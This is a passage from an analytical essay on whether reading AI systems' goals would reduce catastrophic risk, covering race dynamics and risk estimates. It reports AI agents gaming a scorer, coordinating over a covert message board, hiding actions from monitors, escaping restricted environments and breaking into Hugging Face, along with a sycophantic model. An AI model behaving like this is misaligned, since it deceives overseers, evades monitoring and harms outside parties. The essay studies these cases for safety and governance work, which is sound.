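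Knowing how capable a rival is can also do harm. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which developers gain speed by giving up safety, and the fastest one wins. When everybody knows everybody else's capability, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is

Δ / e,

up to a maximum of 1. Here Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, and e is how bad it is to lose to a rival, as a fraction of how bad a disaster would be. If the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.8, the chance of avoiding disaster is 25 per cent. The leader can see that the race is close and cuts safety to stay in front. In this model, giving developers more knowledge of their positions can increase the overall risk.

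But in that model, the developer with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager allow for luck and find that revealing capabilities is usually safer than keeping them private, partly because developers no longer race in the mistaken belief that they are behind. Revealing capabilities is the most dangerous arrangement only when a small advantage almost guarantees victory. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

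Being able to read AI systems' goals would give competing developers new information about each other's systems and make a new kind of agreement possible. Suppose the furniture maker and a competitor each want to put an AI system in charge of their firm's bank account. They agree that neither will do so until an inspector they both trust has read the system's goals. No inspector can do that today. If one could, each owner could find out whether the other was about to hand over his account to a dangerous system, and neither would have to rush because he suspected the other of neglecting safety.

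A reading of his own system would help the furniture maker less with this problem. It could show him that going ahead was dangerous, but it wouldn't show him what his competitor would do if he stopped. Gan's labs already know how dangerous their own work is, and they race anyway. **For an agreement, the more useful information is about the rival.**

A developer could still influence its rivals by publishing an inspection that found dangerous goals in its own system. If the rivals train their systems in similar ways, the result is evidence that those systems have the same fault, and it might persuade them all that the danger is high enough to justify slowing down. But the developer would have an obvious commercial reason to keep the result to itself.

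None of this changes the prize for winning, which is the main driver of Gan's race. If the prize didn't depend on speed, his labs would take 55 months, and the risk would be 12 per cent even without a common rule. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner in the earlier example promises half the prize to causes that its rivals value as much as winning. Losing is then half as bad for them, e falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the winner's chance of avoiding disaster doubles to 50 per cent. A leader could also offer to share some of its technology with a laggard that agrees to leave the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites earlier work finding that this can be in the leader's interest if the laggard isn't too close behind.

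An agreement about AI systems' goals also doesn't limit how fast developers build them. Gan makes this criticism of the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not the pace of development. Two developers could pass every inspection and still race to build more capable systems, with all the dangers that don't come from hidden goals. To limit the pace, they would have to check how much computing power each was using for research.

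Developers would need to check that the inspector had seen every system. A developer could submit one system for inspection while secretly training a more powerful one. Gan points out that when everyone else obeys a common rule, a developer that breaks it by advancing in secret still improves its odds of winning. An inspector can't read the goals of a system that nobody has admitted to building, but a system powerful enough to matter would probably need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide.

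## Whether a clear warning would be acted on

Inspection reduces risk only if somebody acts on what it finds. Amodei is fairly hopeful about this. In his essay on interpretability, he writes that the opacity of AI systems makes it hard to find definitive evidence of the danger, and therefore hard to rally support for dealing with it. But whether proof would rally support depends on whether people are held back mainly by a lack of proof or by financial interests and fear of their rivals.

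Yudkowsky and Soares expect much less. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page on their book's website, they compare AI developers to OceanGate, which took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a small submersible. Critics said that its carbon-fibre hull would fail. OceanGate answered that it had fitted the hull with sensors that would warn of a failure in advance.

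In January 2018, David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, told senior managers that the design of the company's submersible was unsafe. He said monitoring the hull wasn't enough because it could fail within milliseconds, and he refused to authorise crewed tests until someone had scanned it for flaws. The company fired him. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. After a few more deep dives without trouble, the submersible imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

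Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a warning is of little use to people who can't interpret it or don't know how to respond. Engineers with a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls would have known which readings were dangerous, but AI developers have no such theory. When a model tries to kill its operators in a laboratory test, developers can't tell whether it is scheming or playing a role, so they can always decide that the sign probably wasn't real.

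Level-two inspection would fill much of this gap, because developers would know what the reading meant. Lochridge's firing is harder to explain by a lack of theory, because he told his managers plainly what was wrong and they could have called off the dives.

In a 2024 essay, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, doubted that a developer would withdraw an AI system even after catching it trying to escape. By then, he argued, the system might be doing much of the company's research, competitors might be close behind, and colleagues could suggest innocent explanations for a single incident. Developers have since received several real warnings, so we can look at how they responded.

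### The over-flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Before the launch, the standard test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, although they didn't explicitly name flattery as the problem. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for a while, but the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI chose to go by the users' approval over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

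The rollout began on a Thursday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also decided that problems such as deception or a bad personality could block future launches, even if testers' judgement was the only evidence.

OpenAI overrode a vague warning and then corrected the mistake within days. The correction was easy because the company still had the old version and could switch everybody back to it.

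Inspection might not have prevented the launch. Among other changes, training had added an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. If an inspector had reported that the updated model was trying to win users' approval, the report would have explained the testers' unease. But managers who were counting users' approval in the update's favour might have taken it as good news.

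### The break-in at Hugging Face

The warnings of 2026 were more serious. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins two months earlier.

Many of the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. On 12 May, during training, one of them left a note for the others in a shared store of software packages, which gradually became a message board. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the security problem in early July didn't know about the message board and didn't understand the significance of agents communicating.

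On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the board, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had built another board. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, two weeks after the alert.

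Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' reasoning with a researcher from Redwood. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete honestly, and were looking for a way to cheat.

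METR concludes that the agents seem to have launched the attack mainly to understand the automatic scorer, rather than to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also read their records to check how they had got them. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway. Others refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" in its chain of thought. Much of this reasoning was in plain language. OpenAI already had software for detecting such reasoning but didn't run it on these evaluations. When the company later tested its current monitoring system on the records, it found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

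OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but the danger came from elsewhere. A tool for reading goals could likewise go unused where it is needed.

We should be a little cautious about the account of the agents' motives. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had successfully disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. METR also didn't check OpenAI's separate report on the incident.

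### The pauses that followed

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and responded far more strongly than OceanGate did. It immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed each kind of work as it became safe. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, when the company published its account of the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

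OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

Besides the break-in, another reason for the pause was OpenAI's early evidence that Astra, which it hadn't yet released, might have reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Hugging Face had also already announced the break-in, so OpenAI couldn't have dealt with it quietly.

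Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. In mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But by the end of the month, it reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

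The incident rallied some support for slowing down, as Amodei would expect. Prominent safety experts signed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of development, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was important to start building tools for this. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, she guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of the staff of the leading AI companies.

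OpenAI had another warning on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in the restrictions on its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, and somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

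After the July incident, OpenAI had told staff to pause any activity that set off its most severe alerts if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was in that class, they missed the deadline by two hours. OpenAI still acted much faster than it had on the message board, which was first observed about eight weeks before the decision in July to start stopping evaluations.

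OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other tool-using work on its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

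It has since introduced a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This would have helped in September, when people had trouble stopping the run, but not in June, when the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop anything.

METR and Redwood reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

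Two other cases are closer to what supporters of inspection have in mind, because the company acted before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. When a limited group inside the company used it, they saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests.

In late September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best evidence in the record for Amodei's view. But OpenAI made the decision days after pausing training for the second time in three months, when the risks were unusually prominent, and it might have been less careful at another time.

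### Rules that decide what a warning triggers

The staff who let the evaluation continue in June had to use their own judgement. Setting a rule in advance can avoid leaving that decision to people who are busy or under pressure to carry on.

Anthropic used to have a company-wide rule of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable, included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards weren't adequate. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

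This is understandable if a developer that stops alone loses a great deal and makes the world only slightly safer, as it does in some models of racing. However, a pledge to pause is most useful when a developer has a lot to lose by pausing, because that is when people will look hardest for reasons not to pause. Under the new policy, a developer in a close race could verify that its system had a dangerous goal and still not be committed to stopping.

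The White House accord of September 2026 does little to change this. Six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor would make a bad finding harder to hide. But the accord is voluntary, and a company that ignored its auditor's warning couldn't be taken to court for breaking the accord.

Outsiders can pressure a company only if they learn about the warning. METR has called for independent researchers to investigate the root causes of serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The researchers would examine whether the AI agents involved might have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

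At present, the developer sets the terms of an outside investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that it was aware while writing that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

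One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the LessWrong forum, criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US government's transport safety board has after a crash, guaranteed by law if necessary. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, although Anthropic employees are not supposed to tell them about its models' architecture.

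Employees can also pass on warnings, but they may fear for their jobs. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the three had raised concerns inside the company about new designs that could make AI systems harder to understand or control. OpenAI says it fired them for violating its policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

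Too much is in dispute to know whether it is fair to compare them to Lochridge. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now be more reluctant to discuss a worrying result with anyone outside the company.

### Whether a verified goal would be harder to dismiss

Most of these warnings came from what AI systems did, often after the fact, and people could still shut the systems down. A bad goal that inspectors verified before release would be a different kind of warning.

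A clear warning would be harder to explain away. In June, OpenAI's staff saw strange activity during a test of hacking ability, where some strange activity is normal. If an inspector had told them in May that the agents were pursuing a passing score and would break into other companies' systems to get it, they would have had much less reason to let the evaluation continue. They would also have known that erasing the message board wasn't enough, because agents with the same goal would look for another way to cooperate, as they did within days.

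Verification can also change which action is rational. In March, the furniture maker begins to suspect that his purchasing system is pursuing a high score instead of low costs. Suppose replacing it in the busy season would cost him $40,000, and keeping a system with the wrong goal would eventually lose him $200,000. If he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he is right, the expected loss from keeping the system is $20,000, so he keeps it. If an inspector confirms his suspicion, the expected loss is $200,000, so he replaces it.

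But suppose nine-tenths of the losses would fall on his customers and suppliers. His own share is then only $20,000, so if he considers only his own money, he will keep the system even though he knows what it wants. A developer's share of the harm from a catastrophe would be far smaller still.

A finding from inspection would also come before anyone had been harmed, and people tend to respond more strongly to harm that has happened than to harm that someone predicts. A team at OpenAI saw agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the company made no major changes until the agents had hacked somebody else. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample, but it came after a summer in which harm had already happened.

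The biggest difference may be how long a developer would have to stop. OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and ended once engineers had tightened security and improved monitoring. If nobody knew how to repair a bad goal, a pause could last for years. A company willing to lose 11 days of training might still refuse to give up its business, and no developer has yet faced that choice.

A developer might respond to a clear warning by looking for a compromise. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A developer with a similar result could argue that a system with a known bad goal was safe enough to sell as long as it stayed behind the same protections. That might be true of a weak system, but the argument would be dangerous if the system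 could get around those protections.

Being able to verify an AI's goals would therefore probably make developers much more likely to delay a release or spend a few weeks on repairs, and somewhat more likely to accept a long and expensive halt. Outside inspectors and a binding rule would make a halt more likely, because the decision would no longer rest only with the people who would lose money from it.

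Inspection would also matter more if visible warnings became rare. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Yudkowsky and Soares warn that visible signs may fade as systems get better at recognising tests. The agents in July discussed their plans on a message board that investigators could read afterwards. With a more careful system, inspecting its goals might provide the only warning in time.

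## How far risk estimates should move

Suppose the furniture maker thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that his purchasing system is pursuing its quarterly score instead of low costs. He then hears that a reliable inspector has opened an office in town. This shouldn't change his estimate, because her arrival is not evidence about his system.

Hiring her shouldn't change his estimate either, until she reports. If she never makes mistakes, there is a 30 per cent chance that his estimate will rise to 100 per cent and a 70 per cent chance that it will fall to zero. The average of those outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 30 per cent, which is his current estimate.

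The same is true if she sometimes gets it wrong. Suppose she catches 95 per cent of bad goals and wrongly reports 5 per cent of good ones as bad. She then has a 32 per cent chance of reporting a bad goal, and if she does, he should be 89 per cent sure that the goal is bad. If she reports a good goal, his estimate should fall to about 2 per cent. Weighted by how likely each report is, these two estimates still average 30 per cent.

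This follows from a general rule of probability. If M means that the system is misaligned, then

P(M) = P(M | bad report) × P(bad report) + P(M | good report) × P(good report).

Nobody can consistently expect inspection to lower their own estimate of the risk, because anyone who expects that should lower it now. But people who disagree can each expect inspection to change the other's mind. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that advanced systems will have dangerous goals should expect most sceptics to agree after seeing the results, while the sceptics should expect that person to become less worried.

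Inspection can still lower the chance that a bad goal does harm, but only if somebody acts. The furniture maker's expected losses fall as soon as he hires the inspector if he will replace the system after a bad report, but not if he will keep it whatever she says. A vendor might also act in advance, by training its systems more carefully because it knows that inspectors are coming.

### Turning this into a calculation

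We can estimate how much inspection lowers the total risk from five probabilities:

- m is the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI if nobody can inspect goals.
- s is the chance that inspection detects the fault in time, in a case that would otherwise end in that catastrophe.
- a is the chance that people act on the finding.
- f is the chance that their action works.
- o is the chance of some other catastrophe, if misaligned AI doesn't cause one.

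Inspection prevents a catastrophe from misaligned AI only if all three steps succeed, which has a probability of s × a × f. The chance of such a catastrophe therefore falls from m to

m′ = m(1 − saf).

The other dangers can strike only if misaligned AI hasn't already caused a catastrophe, so the new total is

m′ + (1 − m′)o.

The total falls by m × saf × (1 − o). The factor (1 − o) accounts for the fact that a future that escapes misaligned AI can still go wrong in another way.

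### Christiano's estimates

In 2023, Paul Christiano published his guesses about what would happen within ten years of the arrival of AI that makes human labour obsolete. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. He added 9 per cent for most people dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, and 15 per cent for humanity ruining its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia. His total was a 46 per cent chance that we irreversibly mess up our future.

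In 100 futures that match these odds, AI systems take over in 22, and 24 of the other 78 go wrong for another reason. So o is 24/78, or about 31 per cent.

Suppose inspection catches every misaligned system, people always act, and the action always works. This prevents a takeover in 22 of every 100 futures, but those futures still face the other dangers, and about 7 of them go wrong anyway. The total risk therefore falls from 46 per cent to about 31 per cent.

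The risk falls much less if success is less than perfect. Suppose inspection detects the fault nine times in ten, people act on 60 per cent of the findings, and half of those actions work. The product of these rates, saf, is 0.27, so the chance of a takeover falls from 22 to 16 per cent, and the total risk falls from 46 to about 42 per cent.

| Detection (s) | Action (a) | Success of the action (f) | Total risk |
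|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | – | – | 46% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 41.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 39.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 37.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30.8% |

Perfecting the inspection alone lowers the risk by only another half a point, while perfecting the repairs lowers it by another four points. Once inspection works fairly well, most of the remaining gain comes from acting on the findings and learning how to fix the problems they reveal.

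These values of s, a and f are guesses. Auditors have found goals that other researchers planted, training has repaired visible faults in small models, and OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. We can't infer from these cases how often the three steps would succeed with a system capable of taking over.

Christiano also divides the 22 per cent by who builds the system. He puts the chance of a takeover by AI that people build at 15 per cent, and by smarter AI that those systems build later at 7 per cent. People may find it hard to inspect the later systems. If inspection and response work perfectly for the systems that people build but do nothing about the later ones, the total falls only to about 36 per cent. With the more modest values, it falls to about 43 per cent. These estimates could be too pessimistic, since AI systems whose goals people have checked could help to check their successors.

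Christiano's figures already allow for realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. He guessed that without any such efforts, the chance of a takeover by AI that people build would be about 50 per cent instead of 15, although he wasn't sure that imagining no effort at all makes sense. Some of the efforts he had in mind may involve inspection. If so, the 22 per cent already includes part of inspection's benefit, and subtracting the full benefit would count that part twice. Suppose he thought there was a one in five chance that inspection would arrive and work as well as in the modest example. If he then learned that it had, his total should fall to 42.5 per cent instead of 41.9, so the correction is small.

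### Higher and lower starting estimates

People disagree widely about m, and they also disagree about o. One blogger who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book arrived at a low value of m by multiplying five guesses:

- a 90 per cent chance that people build superintelligent agents
- a 30 per cent chance that ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned
- a 30 per cent chance that better methods fail too
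- a 40 per cent chance that people don't shut the systems down after some near misses
- an 80 per cent chance that the systems are able to kill or disempower everyone.

The product is 2.6 per cent. The blogger gives about an 8 per cent chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, put the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 30 per cent, and the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35 to 40 per cent. The table uses the middle of that range. It also includes a hypothetical pessimist who is 95 per cent sure of a takeover and shares Christiano's view of the other dangers.

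| Starting point | Misaligned AI (m) | Other catastrophe (o) | Total now | Total if saf = 0.27 | Total if saf = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blogger | 2.6% | 8% | 11% | 10% | 8% |
| Christiano | 22% | 31% | 46% | 42% | 31% |
| Lifland | 30% | 11% | 38% | 30% | 11% |
| The pessimist | 95% | 31% | 97% | 79% | 31% |

Lifland's total starts below Christiano's, but perfect inspection and response would lower it by almost twice as many percentage points, because misaligned AI accounts for about four-fifths of the risk on Lifland's figures and slightly less than half on Christiano's. A reader who commented on Christiano's figures also doubted that anything except a takeover was likely to ruin the future, arguing that the world is very robust and that derailing it would take active effort. If o were 5 per cent, Christiano's total would start at 26 per cent, and perfect inspection and response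 would remove four-fifths of it.

So the value of inspection depends heavily on how well society would cope with dangers other than misalignment, such as new weapons, generals who seek power and the loss of most jobs. Someone who expects society to cope well should be very excited about reading AI systems' goals, and much more excited than someone who is equally worried about misaligned AI but expects society to cope badly.

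The pessimist's 18-point fall is misleading, because the reasons for a high m are often reasons for a low f. Yudkowsky expects a takeover partly because he doubts that people could repair a bad goal even if they saw it. If f is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the pessimist's total falls by less than two points. Other pessimists worry mainly about a. Another of Christiano's readers put the risk above 95 per cent unless governments and companies respond effectively, so that reader's overall estimate depended almost entirely on how likely such a response was.

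On the blogger's account, inspection would matter mostly because it would make a shutdown more likely. Verifying that an AI had a dangerous goal would be like a near miss in which nobody got hurt. If that raised the chance of a shutdown from 60 to 80 per cent, the risk from misaligned AI would halve, to 1.3 per cent.

### Lowering one of Carlsmith's premises

We can also work from Carlsmith's six premises. In April 2021, Carlsmith gave each one a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

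| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder than building systems that seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity loses power | 40% |
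| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1 per cent, which he rounded to 5. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, but he didn't publish new figures for the separate premises. His estimates cover only power-seeking by misaligned systems, so they correspond to m and leave out misuse.

Inspection bears most directly on the third premise, but only on part of it. Competition and carelessness might still lead people to deploy a system they know is dangerous, and Carlsmith didn't say how much of the 40 per cent such deployments account for.

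If inspection halved the probability of the third premise, to 20 per cent, the product would also halve, to 2.6 per cent, provided the later probabilities stayed the same. But those might rise. Inspection would mostly prevent cases in which decent developers make an honest mistake, so a larger share of the remaining cases would involve developers who went ahead knowing that the goal was bad, and they might be slower to correct the damage. If the fourth premise therefore rose from 65 to 80 per cent and the fifth from 40 to 55, the product would be 4.3 per cent, and most of the reduction would be lost.

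The probabilities of the later premises could also fall, because people who can read a system's goals can intervene before it has gained much power. If the probabilities of the third, fourth and fifth premises each fell by a quarter, the product would be 2.2 per cent. How far they would fall depends on who would still deploy dangerous systems once inspection was possible, and on whether anyone else could stop them.

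Some critics think multiplying premises produces estimates that are too low. Carlsmith warns that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument with more premises tends to get a lower estimate. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* points out that ten extra premises at 99 per cent each would lower an estimate by about a tenth, even if they were all trivial. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5 per cent, though he admitted he was used to thinking in terms of six.

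Lifland makes a different objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks the report should focus on how we could reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than on how we could avoid one. Stopping one dangerous system isn't enough, because somebody may build another. If three systems would each cause a catastrophe unless stopped, and people have an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping each one, they have only about a 50 per cent chance of stopping all three.

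Both objections apply to the calculation with s, a and f. Multiplying three guesses may understate how useful inspection is, for the same reason that multiplying six may understate the probability of catastrophe. But treating the danger as a single event overstates how useful inspection is.

### The 2020 survey

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers how a catastrophe would come about if AI caused one. They sent the survey in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and 75 people replied.

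The survey described five scenarios. In the first, a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. The next two come from Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*. In one, people gradually lose influence to systems with easily measured goals, and in the other, many systems learn to seek influence and eventually seize it. The last two are war and deliberate misuse.

The median answer for each of these scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. These figures don't add up to 100 because the median answer to each question can come from a different person. When Clarke and colleagues added up each person's answers for the three scenarios with misaligned AI, the median total was 50 per cent.

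The researchers disagreed a lot despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. Most also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey, the median estimate of the overall chance of a catastrophe was about 10 per cent, and individual estimates ranged from 0.1 to 100 per cent.

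Together, the two medians give a rough idea of how much this group might have expected inspection to lower the risk. If the total risk is 10 per cent and half of it comes from misaligned AI, perfect inspection and response would lower it to just over 5 per cent. With saf at 0.27, it would fall to 8.7 per cent.

This probably overstates the benefit, because inspectors might approve the systems in the scenario about easily measured goals. If inspection helped only with the other two scenarios, and they made up a third of the risk, perfect success would leave a total risk of about 7 per cent.

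The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers answered before anybody had seen AI agents break into another company's systems or developers pause their work in response. They may well divide the risk differently today.

### Newer estimates of what a strong response could achieve

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7 per cent if there is strong political will to prevent it, and at 75 per cent if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. On these figures, the strongest response would prevent about nine-tenths of the takeovers that would happen with almost no effort. That reduction comes from every kind of effort, so we can't credit all of it to inspection. But it suggests that a and f could be much higher than in the modest example if governments took the danger seriously.

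In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described a regulatory system closer to inspection followed by action. Outside assessors would have the same access as a company's employees and would estimate how much risk the company was about to create. The government would then forbid the company to exceed a risk limit. A company whose model had tried to make its successor loyal to itself would have a strong reason to withdraw that model and wait until the company had better protections.

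In the worked example, an unrestricted race carries a 75 per cent chance of takeover, and the regulation cuts this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. That prevents 47 per cent of takeovers. If the same fraction applied to Christiano's figures, his total would fall from 46 to about 39 per cent, rather than to 42 as in the modest example. The larger drop is plausible because the law would require companies to act on what the assessors found.

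The AI Futures Project offers these numbers only "for the sake of example". The numbers also include the benefits of slowing down, such as more time for safety research, so they don't measure the effect of inspection alone. The project warns that the plan needs competent assessors who can resist pressure from the companies, and that a malicious government could use it against a company it disliked.

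Even if the plan worked, the remaining risk would be very high. The limit on each company's risk of causing a takeover would average roughly 1 per cent a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, there would be a 42 per cent chance that at least one of them would cause a takeover. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

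Gan adds a less alarming case, in which the regulation cuts the risk from 25 to 10 per cent. He chose 10 per cent so that the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up) would fall by the same proportion in both cases. But the regulation prevents 60 per cent of the catastrophes when the risk starts at 25 per cent, and only 47 per cent when it starts at 75, because a world that escapes one disaster is more likely to suffer another soon afterwards when the danger is very high.

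The calculation with s, a and f leaves this out, so it lowers very high estimates too much. In Christiano's case, a saf of 0.27 is equivalent to cutting the cumulative hazard by about 30 per cent. The same proportional cut would lower the pessimist's total from 97 to 92 per cent, whereas the calculation lowers it to 79.

### Where the calculation could mislead

The values of s, a and f have to describe the cases that would otherwise end in catastrophe, which may not be typical. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are reckless. Careful developers act on 90 per cent of bad findings and succeed in 80 per cent of their repairs, while reckless developers act on 30 per cent and succeed in 20 per cent. The averages are 60 and 50 per cent, as in the modest example. But if reckless developers would cause three-quarters of the catastrophes, their results should get three-quarters of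 the weight. With s at 0.9, saf is about 0.20, and Christiano's total falls to 43 per cent.

The futures in which inspection prevents a takeover may not be typical either. The calculation assumes that they face the same 31 per cent chance of another catastrophe as other futures. Their chance might be higher, because they contain very powerful and obedient AI systems controlled by people who nearly let a takeover happen. If it were 50 per cent, perfect inspection would leave Christiano's total at 35 per cent instead of 31. But a narrow escape might make people more careful. If that lowered the chance to 15 per cent, the total would be 27.

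Inspection could also increase o for everyone, for example by letting a dictator confirm that his AI soldiers are loyal, or by encouraging developers to go faster. In the modest example, an increase in o from 31 to about 36 per cent would cancel the whole benefit of inspection. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty in o, so there is good reason to worry about how people would use inspection as well as how well it would work.

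The categories overlap too. A war might start because two countries are racing to build AI, and a misaligned system might then use the war to take over. Inspection might prevent the takeover but not the war, so whoever estimates m and o has to decide where to count such a case. The line between good and ruined futures is also unclear. Another reader of Christiano's figures asked where to put a dictatorship that lasts a thousand years and then ends.

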